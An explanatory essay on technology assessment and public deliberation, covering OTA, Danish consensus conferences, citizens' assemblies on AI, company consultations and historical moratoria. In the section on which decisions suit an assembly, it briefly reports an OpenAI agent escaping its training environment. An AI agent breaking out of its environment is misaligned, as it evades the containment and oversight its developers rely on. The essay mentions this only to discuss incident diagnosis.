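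The 1983 study found that polygraphs detected deception in criminal investigations better than chance, but with a significant rate of error. It found very little evidence that they worked for screening. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limits employers' use of the tests, and The New Atlantis credits the study with much of the influence behind the law. But the law came five years later, and it exempts government employers, whose plans had prompted the request for the study.

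The polygraph was also about sixty years old by then, so researchers had much more evidence to review than they would for a new technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that technology assessment has rarely achieved its original aim of informing collective decisions about risks in advance, and has tended to move to easier questions.

### Studies that came too late

Most OTA studies took much longer than nine months. The 18 reports that OTA's staff reviewed in 1993 took 26 months on average, slightly longer than the two-year life of a Congress. Congressional staff complained that reports often came too late for the meetings where committees settled a bill's text. At the pace of OpenAI's launches in autumn 2026, a company would release more than seventy products and updates in 26 months.

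The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also completed a technology assessment too late to help Congress decide whether to pass a related law. In 2001 Congress told GAO to carry out a trial assessment, and three senators asked for one on border control technologies. After consulting congressional staff, GAO agreed to study biometrics, such as fingerprints and facial recognition. It published the report in November 2002, six months after Congress had passed a law requiring biometric identifiers in visas. Officials could still use the report when deciding how to carry out the law.

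OTA could work faster when its staff already knew a subject. An experienced director took six months to finish a short study on exploring the Moon and Mars. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former assistant director Peter Blair says that when Congress was working on clean air legislation in the late 1980s, OTA's staff could tell both sides of a committee how a particular provision would affect a given state because they had already done the long assessment. The 1993 review also found that several of the slower reports contributed to laws passed up to five years after publication.

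### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut spending on Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded OTA, praised its work but argued that other agencies could do it. Other critics thought OTA was too slow. Many Republicans also considered it biased, especially after its reports in the 1980s cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

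Blair thinks the missile reports were not the main reason for the closure. OTA worked mostly for committee chairs, so when a third of the membership changed, many new members knew nothing about it and had no reason to defend it. Closing it also let the party claim it had abolished a whole agency. Anger at the missile reports may still have given some members a reason to close OTA rather than another agency.

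Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on 29 September 1995, although the House had narrowly approved a compromise to keep it. The compromise would have moved OTA into the Library of Congress and cut its budget by about a third, according to The Scientist's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*. House and Senate negotiators dropped the compromise on 27 July, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do that, but the final budget left the money out.

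OTA depended on Congress, which it advised, for its subjects, budget and survival. The 1972 law described OTA's findings as "one factor" for Congress to consider, and committees did not have to wait for a study before voting.

### The Danish consensus conference

OTA consulted thousands of outsiders a year, but mostly experts and organised interests. Denmark also consulted ordinary citizens. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it and encourage public debate, as Heierbacher explains in *The Danish Board of Technology*. The Board's best-known invention was the consensus conference, in which a small group of lay people questions experts and writes a report.

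The Board first chose a subject on which parliament was likely to need advice. It then advertised for volunteers and used their letters to pick about 15 people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds who had no special knowledge of the subject. In later years it sent invitations to randomly chosen people. Citizens' assemblies also use random selection but are usually much larger.

The panel spent two preparatory weekends reading background material, deciding which questions to ask and helping to choose the experts. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) stresses that the citizens set the agenda. This matters because an expert asked about genetically modified animals may talk about yields and safety, while a lay panel may first want to know why anyone needs them.

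The conference was open to the public and usually lasted three or four days. Experts answered the panel's questions on the first day, and the panel cross-examined them on the second. The citizens then withdrew to write their report, often late into the night, and looked for conclusions they could all accept. On the last day they read it aloud to the experts, politicians and journalists. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the panel's conclusions. The Board then sent the report to parliament.

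The panel still relied on the experts for its facts. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, for example, experts told the citizens that patents could not cover medical treatments. Lay people can hardly check such a legal claim over a weekend, so the choice of experts could affect the result as much as the choice of citizens.

### What the Danish conferences changed

The first Danish conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animals in a biotechnology research programme. This decision came early enough to affect which research took place. OTA rarely had influence at that stage. Richard Sclove, an American writer who campaigned for similar conferences in the United States, also credited the Danish ones with influencing limits on food irradiation and on employers' and insurers' use of genetic tests.

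It is hard to know how much the panels contributed. Denmark passed its law on employers' use of health information in 1996, seven years after the conference on mapping the human genome, and trade unions and politicians had their own reasons to support it. Parliament might have refused to fund gene technology in animals anyway, since many Danes already disliked the idea. The conferences probably made such decisions easier to defend, because politicians could point to citizens who had studied the evidence.

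Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament to find out what difference the conferences made. He concluded that public participation should help existing institutions make decisions and should not replace them. The Danish conferences worked this way, since a panel's report did not bind parliament.

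The Board was no better protected than OTA. The Danish government cut the Board's funding from the 2012 budget, and parliament abolished it as a public body. A non-profit foundation took over its name and work on 20 June 2012. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such offices, describes the foundation as funded by commercial income. It can still run citizens' panels, but it now needs clients to pay for them.

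### Assessing a technology while it changes

If assessors wait until a technology is finished, their report may come after the important design choices have been made, but a report on an early version can soon be out of date. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues that the dilemma rests on questionable assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and that effective assessment is still possible. Two newer methods are meant to achieve this by studying a technology while researchers are developing it.

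Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s. It aims to involve users, critics and regulators in designing a technology while the design is still easy to change. In a 1997 article, Johan Schot and Arie Rip described several ways to do this, including protected trials. For example, a city might let a few hundred electric cars onto its streets and have drivers, engineers and officials meet regularly to compare problems. If drivers feared running out of power, the maker could change the battery while the city reconsidered where to put chargers.

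An AI developer could do the same with teachers while building a homework tool. Teachers might ask for the tool to give hints first, which is easier to add before a million pupils are used to instant solutions. But the developer can choose which teachers to invite, reject their advice and release the tool anyway. People invited to improve a product may also find it awkward to argue that nobody should build it.

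Real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in the United States in 2002, runs alongside a whole field of research. Its researchers look for lessons in earlier technologies and map who is funding and doing the new work. They also track what the public knows and fears, and discuss possible futures with scientists and citizens. They repeat these studies as the field changes, so that early mistakes need not go uncorrected for years.

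The largest trial was at Arizona State University, which opened a centre for nanotechnology in 2005 with federal money. Congress had passed a law in 2003 telling the national nanotechnology programme to gather public views, for example through citizens' panels. In 2008 the centre and its partners ran panels in six parts of the country on using technology to enhance human abilities. No agency had to follow the panels' advice. Repeating a study keeps its findings current, which helps with a technology like AI, but it doesn't give them more authority.

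### Who assesses AI in 2026?

Parliaments, auditors and specialist institutes now all publish assessments of AI. They differ greatly in what they can examine and how soon they report.

| Body | Access | Usual speed | Must a decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European parliamentary offices | Published research, interviews and released products | Months for a briefing, a year or more for a full study | No |
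| US Government Accountability Office | Federal agencies' records, but no general right to see companies' models | Short briefings within months, full assessments in about a year or more | No |
| UK and US national AI institutes | Some models before release, by agreement with developers | Days or weeks of testing, with public results sometimes later | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research and its experts' knowledge | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | No |

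Parliamentary offices can respond quickly with short papers. The German parliament's office published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's launch. OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4, but the paper could still help members with questions that did not depend on the version, such as how schools should set exams. These offices are less useful for judging whether a particular new model is dangerous, because they generally see it when everyone else does.

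GAO has taken over part of OTA's role. In 2019 it created a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 to 140 analysts, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's large staff and its place in Congress's routine work probably make it harder to abolish than OTA was. But Blair told Statecraft that GAO had not reproduced OTA's peer review or its access to expert staff and outside advisers. In 2025 GAO said it was difficult to draw firm conclusions about the human and environmental effects of generative AI, partly because developers did not disclose some key technical information. A parliamentary office with more analysts would have the same difficulty unless the law let it demand that information.

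National AI institutes examine the technology most directly. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, followed within months. Their staff test models, for example to see how much they could help someone attack a computer network. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic could use the results before it released the model on 22 October, but the public could not read them until the institutes published their findings on 19 November.

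These institutes depend on developers for early access to models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. They can test downloadable models without permission, but only once those models are public and nobody can recall them. Their work also focuses on security and dangerous capabilities, so an institute could test whether a model helps people make bombs without assessing whether schools should adopt it.

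The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on a wider range of risks and, like OTA, does not recommend policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to advise on it. His team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before its publication in January, OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note saying that the risks might be greater than the report suggested. The team considered one report a year too slow for the field, so it published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. A second full edition followed in February 2026.

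The updates shorten the wait for information from about a year to a few months. They also give governments a shared account of the evidence, which is valuable when ministers would otherwise hear mainly from companies. But no government has agreed to delay a release until the next edition, and the people who write the updates have no right to inspect a secret model.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers because it is a regulator. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw them from the market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it usually has to act after the model is in use.

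A legislature could require an assessment before a decision is made. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and courts can halt a project if an agency skips the study or does it badly. But an agency that has done the study properly may approve the project even if the findings are bad. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that such assessments have sometimes become largely procedural. A similar rule for AI would give the public time and information before a release, but someone would still need the authority to block the release.

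## What have citizens' assemblies and company consultations decided about AI?

Citizens' assemblies and company consultations have decided almost nothing about AI, because governments and companies stayed free to ignore their answers. Groups of ordinary people have studied AI and recommended laws, taxes and new public bodies, and AI companies have asked thousands of others how a model should behave.

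The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, a method called sortition. As in a Danish consensus conference, the members study a subject and give their recommendations to whoever can act on them, but they usually settle disagreements by vote. Uptake is the extent to which those in power act on the recommendations.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they were recruited and what they did.

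The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Each person received a letter with a link to a short survey about AI and an offer to join the assembly. Of those invited, 734 answered the survey, and 177 of them, about one in forty of the people invited, were willing to commit four days. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right.

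A simple lottery among the volunteers would have reproduced those differences, so the organisers adjusted each person's chance of selection to bring the assembly closer to the population. The assembly included 15 of the roughly 87 volunteers with a degree (17%) and 25 of the roughly 90 without one (28%). The organisers balanced age, sex, education and political position at the same time, and used the same method to replace anyone who dropped out.

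| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| Had a university degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers measure. People willing to spend two weekends on AI policy probably differ from their neighbours in other ways, and these members were unusually regular voters. The group was also small enough for one or two refusals to affect its make-up, as the 8.1% of members on the right were only three people.

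The first day was mostly spent learning. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs, and two Swiss parliamentarians discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. On the second day the members questioned experts, then split into small groups to identify what mattered most. After a vote they had eight clusters of issues. On the third day they cut these to five by merging some and dropping one, and wrote objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed. The organisers edited the text on a large screen while everyone watched, so that nobody could change its meaning afterwards.

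The organisers count 20 proposals, though the English version of their report lists 19. The members wanted a new federal office for AI, lasting public money for research, and a tax on providers whose AI causes permanent job losses. They also proposed a label for work made by humans, a right for authors to keep their work out of AI systems, and an independent body to audit good practice.

In the preamble, the members also worried that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and they asked that everyone stay free to choose whether to use it. Yet no proposal limited how fast AI should advance or explicitly gave a public body the power to refuse a new model. The members had picked the five issues themselves, so this is some evidence that people who study AI for four days don't necessarily ask for a halt. The evidence is weak because the assembly was small and nobody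 asked them directly about a halt.

The choice of host may also have influenced the outcome. The EPFL AI Center helped pay for the assembly and provided its main speaker. The members then recommended secure funding for AI research, citing EPFL as an example, and on average they viewed AI more favourably afterwards. They may have found the evidence reassuring, and they rated the organisers highly for neutrality. Still, an assembly on whether to restrict AI would be more convincing if critics of AI had helped choose the speakers.

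No one is required to respond to the Swiss assembly's proposals. The organisers offer them as a basis for debate and plan to explore how politicians might use them. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months, but the assembly ended after four days, and someone would have to organise that campaign.

### Ireland's missing assembly

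Ireland has more experience of citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, and it has run smaller exercises on AI. The Government of Ireland's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022* reports that 41 people aged 12 to 24 made 12 recommendations to a minister that year. From September to December 2024, IPPOSI, an organisation that brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, convened a jury of 24 people, chosen to represent the population, to consider AI in healthcare.

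The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jury made 25 recommendations. The most important was to establish by law a regulator that would license the use of AI in healthcare, set standards and punish breaches. A separate commissioner would handle complaints from the public. Because the regulator could refuse a licence, the proposal was close to a decision point, though only for one sector. The jury made its case in an open letter to two ministers, who had no legal duty to reply.

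A national assembly would carry more weight. The Irish parliament's committee on AI called for one in December 2025, among the 85 recommendations in its first report. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* gives its purpose as inclusive public dialogue and "democratic input on AI policy and ethics". When Dáil Éireann (2026), the lower house, debated the report in February, the junior minister Niamh Smyth called an open civic discussion "a really good idea" but did not promise an assembly.

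The committee repeated its request on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that a change which might affect up to 40% of Irish jobs warranted "broad and inclusive democratic engagement". A week later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, told Dáil Éireann that he had instead proposed a forum in which the government, trade unions and employers would examine AI's effects on work.

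Martin announced the forum in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He also planned a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. On 3 November, The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported that Geoghegan was proposing a citizens' assembly on AI's trade-offs. Ireland had not begun recruiting members for an assembly eleven months after the committee first asked for one.

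### Why some assemblies changed the law

Both houses of the Irish parliament pass resolutions to establish a citizens' assembly and set its terms of reference. According to the official Citizens' Assembly website, the prime minister nominates an independent chair, and the authorities undertake to consider the recommendations and respond publicly. The recommendations are not binding. In an exchange recorded in *Citizens' Assembly on Education*, the prime minister of the day said that the government had carried out many recommendations but that neither it nor parliament had to adopt every one.

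Two Irish assemblies nevertheless led to constitutional changes. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all circumstances. In 2017 a majority recommended allowing abortion for any reason early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban in May 2018.

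The follow-up to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate was more disappointing. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

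Ministers and members of parliament then weakened or dropped many of the other proposals. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, and the law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours. In February 2021 the citizens gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

One of the convention's abandoned proposals was a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until researchers had assessed their effects on health and the climate. In September 2020 Macron mocked opponents of 5G as wanting to go back to oil lamps and said he did not believe in the "Amish model". The government began auctioning the radio frequencies two weeks later.

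Ireland's constitution can change only through a referendum, which explains much of the difference. A government that wanted to allow abortion had to ask the voters eventually, so the assembly was preparing for a referendum that was needed anyway. The French proposals mostly needed ordinary laws, budgets and decrees, and ministers could alter each one before it was adopted because Macron's promise had no legal force.

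The number of proposals mattered too. Irish voters faced one question at a time, while different opponents, such as airlines or car makers, could fight each of the 149 French proposals separately. The Swiss proposals on AI have the same weakness, because the new office, the tax and the label would each need a separate decision.

Assemblies probably deserve only part of the credit for the Irish results. Public opinion was already moving towards both changes, and other referendums that followed an assembly have failed. In March 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care, by 68% and 74%, after the government changed the wording an assembly had proposed. The Journal, an Irish news site, has since asked whether the country's long enthusiasm for citizens' assemblies is over. That may help explain the government's reluctance to hold one on AI.

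### What the companies asked

AI companies began their own consultations in the early 2020s. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles for it to follow. The participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions. Researchers removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained an experimental model on the result.

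This exercise, known as Collective Constitutional AI, showed that public input could shape a working model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore reports that in some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Landemore is a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, so she has a stake in the idea. She is critical of what Anthropic did next. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. A small internal team wrote it with contributions from a few outside experts and from Claude itself, and did not open the process to the people who use the model.

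In 2023 OpenAI also ran a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes of ways to consult people. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never grew into anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer sensitive questions, and revised some of its rules for the models in response.

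Meta, the owner of Facebook, did the most to get people talking to each other. In 2022 it worked with Stanford University to hold online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It held two more of these events, called Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024. Each had over 1,000 participants and covered questions such as how long companies should keep data and whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are. Landemore wants Meta to turn these occasional events into a permanent institution.

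In the largest of these exercises, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in one week in 2025. The interviews covered how people used AI and what they hoped to get from it. They could not represent people who avoid AI. The exercise also involved the least deliberation, since participants did not discuss anything with each other or reach a joint conclusion.

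The companies wanted to know how a model should behave, or what people wanted from it. OpenAI's grants, for example, funded ways of deciding "what rules AI systems should follow". No company asked participants whether it should build its next model, or how long it should wait before doing so. Participants in a Community Forum could argue that a chatbot should always identify itself as a machine, but they were not asked to vote on whether the chatbot should exist.

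The companies had practical reasons for asking the public only about how models should behave. These questions were worth asking because companies can change a model's rules within weeks, and the rules affect everyone who uses it. But a company that let the public slow its research might just fall behind its rivals. Even so, consulting people only about a model's behaviour takes its existence for granted.

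### How much power did the public get?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how far an organisation has handed a particular kind of decision to a democratic process. The paper illustrates the levels with rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
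| 0 | None | A company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | People make recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which stands unless the company uses a procedure fixed in advance to amend or veto it | People write the rules, and the company may veto them in this way |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible |
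| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | A vote on the rules begins whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | People control the conditions that start a vote |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums on AI at level 1. They say Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved Anthropic from level 0 to level 1, and note that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles.

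By the same standard, OpenAI's 2023 grants reached level 1 at most, since they paid for prototypes and did not commit the company to anything. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews are hard to place because Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process as a way of making a collective decision, and the people interviewed informed the company but made no collective decision.

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, is an example of level 4 because it makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on general policy is not binding. A process's level of power therefore doesn't show how representative it is. Ovadya and colleagues judge the quality of a process separately from its level, and warn against making the results binding when participants are poorly informed or a campaign could manipulate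 them.

A decision point needs at least level 3. Level 4 has a further advantage for a technology that arrives in small releases, because consultation is automatic. At the lower levels someone has to choose to hold one, and each release may seem too minor to justify it. Irish constitutional referendums are automatic in this sense, because once parliament passes an amendment, a binding vote has to follow even if the government no longer wants one.

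The framework isn't limited to questions about how a model behaves. Ovadya and colleagues mention that a company could put its decisions about releasing new models at level 2. They also suggest that the public might help decide which safety thresholds a more capable model has to meet before release. Both ideas are closer to the question of how fast AI should arrive than anything the companies have asked so far.

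### Can an assembly do without organised power?

Some political scientists distrust assemblies for a reason that better procedures would not remove. They argue that an assembly treats citizens as separate individuals who set their interests aside and reason their way to the common good. In practice, people form their views in unions, churches, parties and movements, and these groups win concessions because they can strike, campaign or turn out voters. These groups also last, so one that loses this year can accept defeat because it expects to bargain again next year, whereas an assembly disbands after submitting its report.

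Lasting groups can settle disputes over an algorithm, as they did in the American system for allocating donated kidneys. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts how doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about ten years over a new algorithm that would help decide who received a transplant. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, and the other groups had to push to be included. Not everyone liked the result, but most of those involved could accept it.

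This objection fits the French case well. Members of the climate convention formed an association to defend their proposals, but no large body of voters backed them, so Macron risked little by disappointing them. The objection is also a respectable reason for Ireland's government to prefer a forum on AI at work. Unlike forty strangers, unions and employers can make a bargain and hold each other to it.

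But organised groups mostly speak for people who are already organised, so pupils whose schools adopt AI, patients, freelance translators and people who have never found a first job may have no seat in a forum of unions and employers. Choosing members by lottery can include some of them. These members don't have to be disinterested, and a translator will still care about translators. Also, few groups could spend ten years on an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

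Ireland's abortion referendum suggests that assemblies and organised politics can work together. The citizens made a recommendation, a committee of politicians examined it, and both sides campaigned before the country voted. The assembly gave politicians a reason to act on a subject many of them had avoided, but its recommendation needed parties and campaigners to go any further.

It also helps if the body that receives the recommendations can carry them out. In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) favour local and regional assemblies partly because no public authority could enforce the conclusions of a global one. A university, for example, could ask an assembly how students and teachers should use generative AI, then adopt the assembly's recommendations itself. But local bodies such as universities can decide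 only how people use AI locally, not which models exist.

### Which decisions suit an assembly?

A 2026 proposal would give assemblies the parts of AI governance that need public judgement and leave the urgent technical work to specialists. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return. Experts can estimate the chance that a system will fail, but they have no special authority to say whether faster medical research is worth that risk. Assemblies are slow, but this does little harm for such questions if they start early enough.

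Citizens' assemblies are less suited to diagnosing an incident. When OpenAI's agent escaped from its training environment, somebody had to find out quickly how it had got out. People chosen by lottery would not have had the skills to do that, and the details might have helped others cause a similar escape. An assembly would also have been too slow. The Swiss one took two weeks from its first session to its last, not counting the weeks of recruitment.

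Officials also have to choose an emergency response within hours or days, but an assembly could set limits on it beforehand. For example, its members could agree that a regulator may suspend a model for up to 30 days on evidence of serious danger, and for longer only with parliament's approval. If parliament adopted that rule, the regulator could act at once, within limits the public had helped set.

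Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the regulator and the company had kept to the rules. It would have time to hear from both, and its members would have no careers in the industry to protect. To judge the company fairly, they would need its internal records, which volunteers cannot get unless a law gives them the right.

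## When has a pause given a society time to decide?

A citizens' assembly needs months to reach a view, and by then a fast-moving technology may have spread too far for the assembly's advice to matter. A moratorium, a temporary halt that people agree to or a government imposes, can give the assembly that time. But people go without whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime.

### When waiting pays

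In 1974 the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, the French economist Claude Henry explained why it can be wise to delay an irreversible step, even one that looks good on average. Arrow and Fisher were considering development in natural areas. A community that leaves a forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth. If it cuts the forest down now, it can't use that information to change its decision. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open so that people can use later information "quasi-option value".

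Suppose a country can deploy an AI system now or wait a year. Deploying now brings a benefit of 10 during that year. Afterwards, there is a 70% chance that the system turns out well and brings another 100, and a 30% chance that it turns out badly and causes a loss of 200.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
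| Wait, learn the outcome, deploy only if it is good | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 | 70 |
| Deploy now, and undo it for 20 if the outcome is bad | 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | 74 |

An official who compares deploying now with never deploying will deploy, because 20 is better than nothing. Waiting is much better than either, at 70, but only if the country learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth 10, which is the 20 from deploying now minus the first year's 10. The difference of 60 between waiting with and without learning is the quasi-option value, and it comes entirely from avoiding a loss of 200 three times in ten.

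If the chance of learning the answer is q, waiting is worth 10 + 60q, which is more than 20 whenever q is above one in six. So a pause can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail to settle the question, provided the possible loss is large and the benefit of starting early is small.

In this example, deploying at once becomes better than waiting if the country can undo the decision at a cost of less than about 33. But that assumes the country spots the bad outcome before the damage is done, which did not happen with leaded petrol.

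The example also assumes that researchers will learn more about the system whether or not anyone uses it. OpenAI argues for releasing AI in steps because it thinks much of this knowledge comes only from use. If that is right, a country that waits may gain nothing. A pause works best when researchers can keep studying a technology in laboratories or small trials while wider use is on hold.

### The biologists who stopped work

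Molecular biologists tried a pause in the 1970s, when they had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after other scientists objected.

On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other spliced in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Researchers seem to have complied, although nobody could have forced them to.

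Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and not to do the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

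Scientists learned little about the actual danger during the halt, but they worked out how to investigate it safely. Better evidence came later. In experiments published in 1979, for example, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that this almost never caused an infection. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules that year. The pause had let people proceed in steps they could correct, instead of choosing only between going ahead and stopping.

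Conditions were unusually favourable for a pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public grants, and no company was yet selling anything made this way. A biologist who waited some months lost little, except perhaps the chance to publish first.

But the public had almost no part in the decision. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

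### A city that took seven months

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say the following year, because Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for some of the riskier experiments that the new rules allowed. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the rules came out. Two weeks later it called for a three-month halt to such work in the city, and it later extended the halt.

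The city then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a small group of residents who were not specialists in the research. Its chairman was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The members met regularly through the autumn, visited laboratories and questioned scientists. At one session, scientists argued for and against the research as if in court.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal rules required, including tests of the bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The board also held that the value of scientific knowledge could not justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens were willing to accept the risk. The council made the recommendations law on 7 February, seven months after the halt began.

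Here a pause did give people time to decide. The halt covered the relevant work, ordinary residents used the time to study it, and an elected body then made a decision that bound the universities and also the city's privately funded laboratories, which the federal rules did not bind. The city could have refused to allow the work, but it had no power over a laboratory in the next town. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the delay evidently didn't drive the industry away.

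### Austria's finished reactor

Austrians got to decide on the Zwentendorf nuclear power station much later in the process. Construction began in 1972, and by 1978 the plant was complete, at a cost of more than 5 billion schillings. In 1976 and 1977 the government organised public debates between experts for and against nuclear power, expecting to reassure people. Audiences instead learned that the experts disagreed and that Austria had not decided where to put the waste.

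Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then put the question to a referendum. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against starting the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the next month.

The vote came after the money had been spent but before the reactor was started. Starting it would have been the hardest step to reverse physically, because running a reactor makes it radioactive and produces waste that lasts for thousands of years. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, so Austria could still have reversed the decision, at a cost. An attempt in parliament to reopen the question failed that year, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended any realistic chance of another attempt.

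The result is hard to read as a judgement on nuclear power alone, because Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they wanted the plant. The refusal also had drawbacks. Austria later built a coal-fired power station nearby, and coal pollutes the air and warms the climate.

### Switzerland's twenty-year pause

On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. It still allowed research, including field trials. The government soon commissioned a 12-million-franc national research programme on the crops' benefits and risks.

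The research was not finished when the five years ran out, so parliament extended the moratorium to 2013 to wait for the results. In 2012, the researchers reported that they had found no evidence that the genetically modified plants they studied harmed health or the environment, and that they expected the crops then available to bring Swiss farmers only small economic benefits. Parliament extended the moratorium again, to 2017, and later to 2021, 2025 and 2030.

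The first extension follows the logic of quasi-option value exactly, since the country was waiting for information it had already paid for. The later extensions need another explanation. For many Swiss farmers, being free of genetic modification is one selling point of their produce, and keeping modified crops separate on small, neighbouring farms would be expensive. Some voters also object to the technology for reasons that no field trial could settle. Because there was so little to gain from the available crops, Swiss politicians had little reason to confront that opposition.

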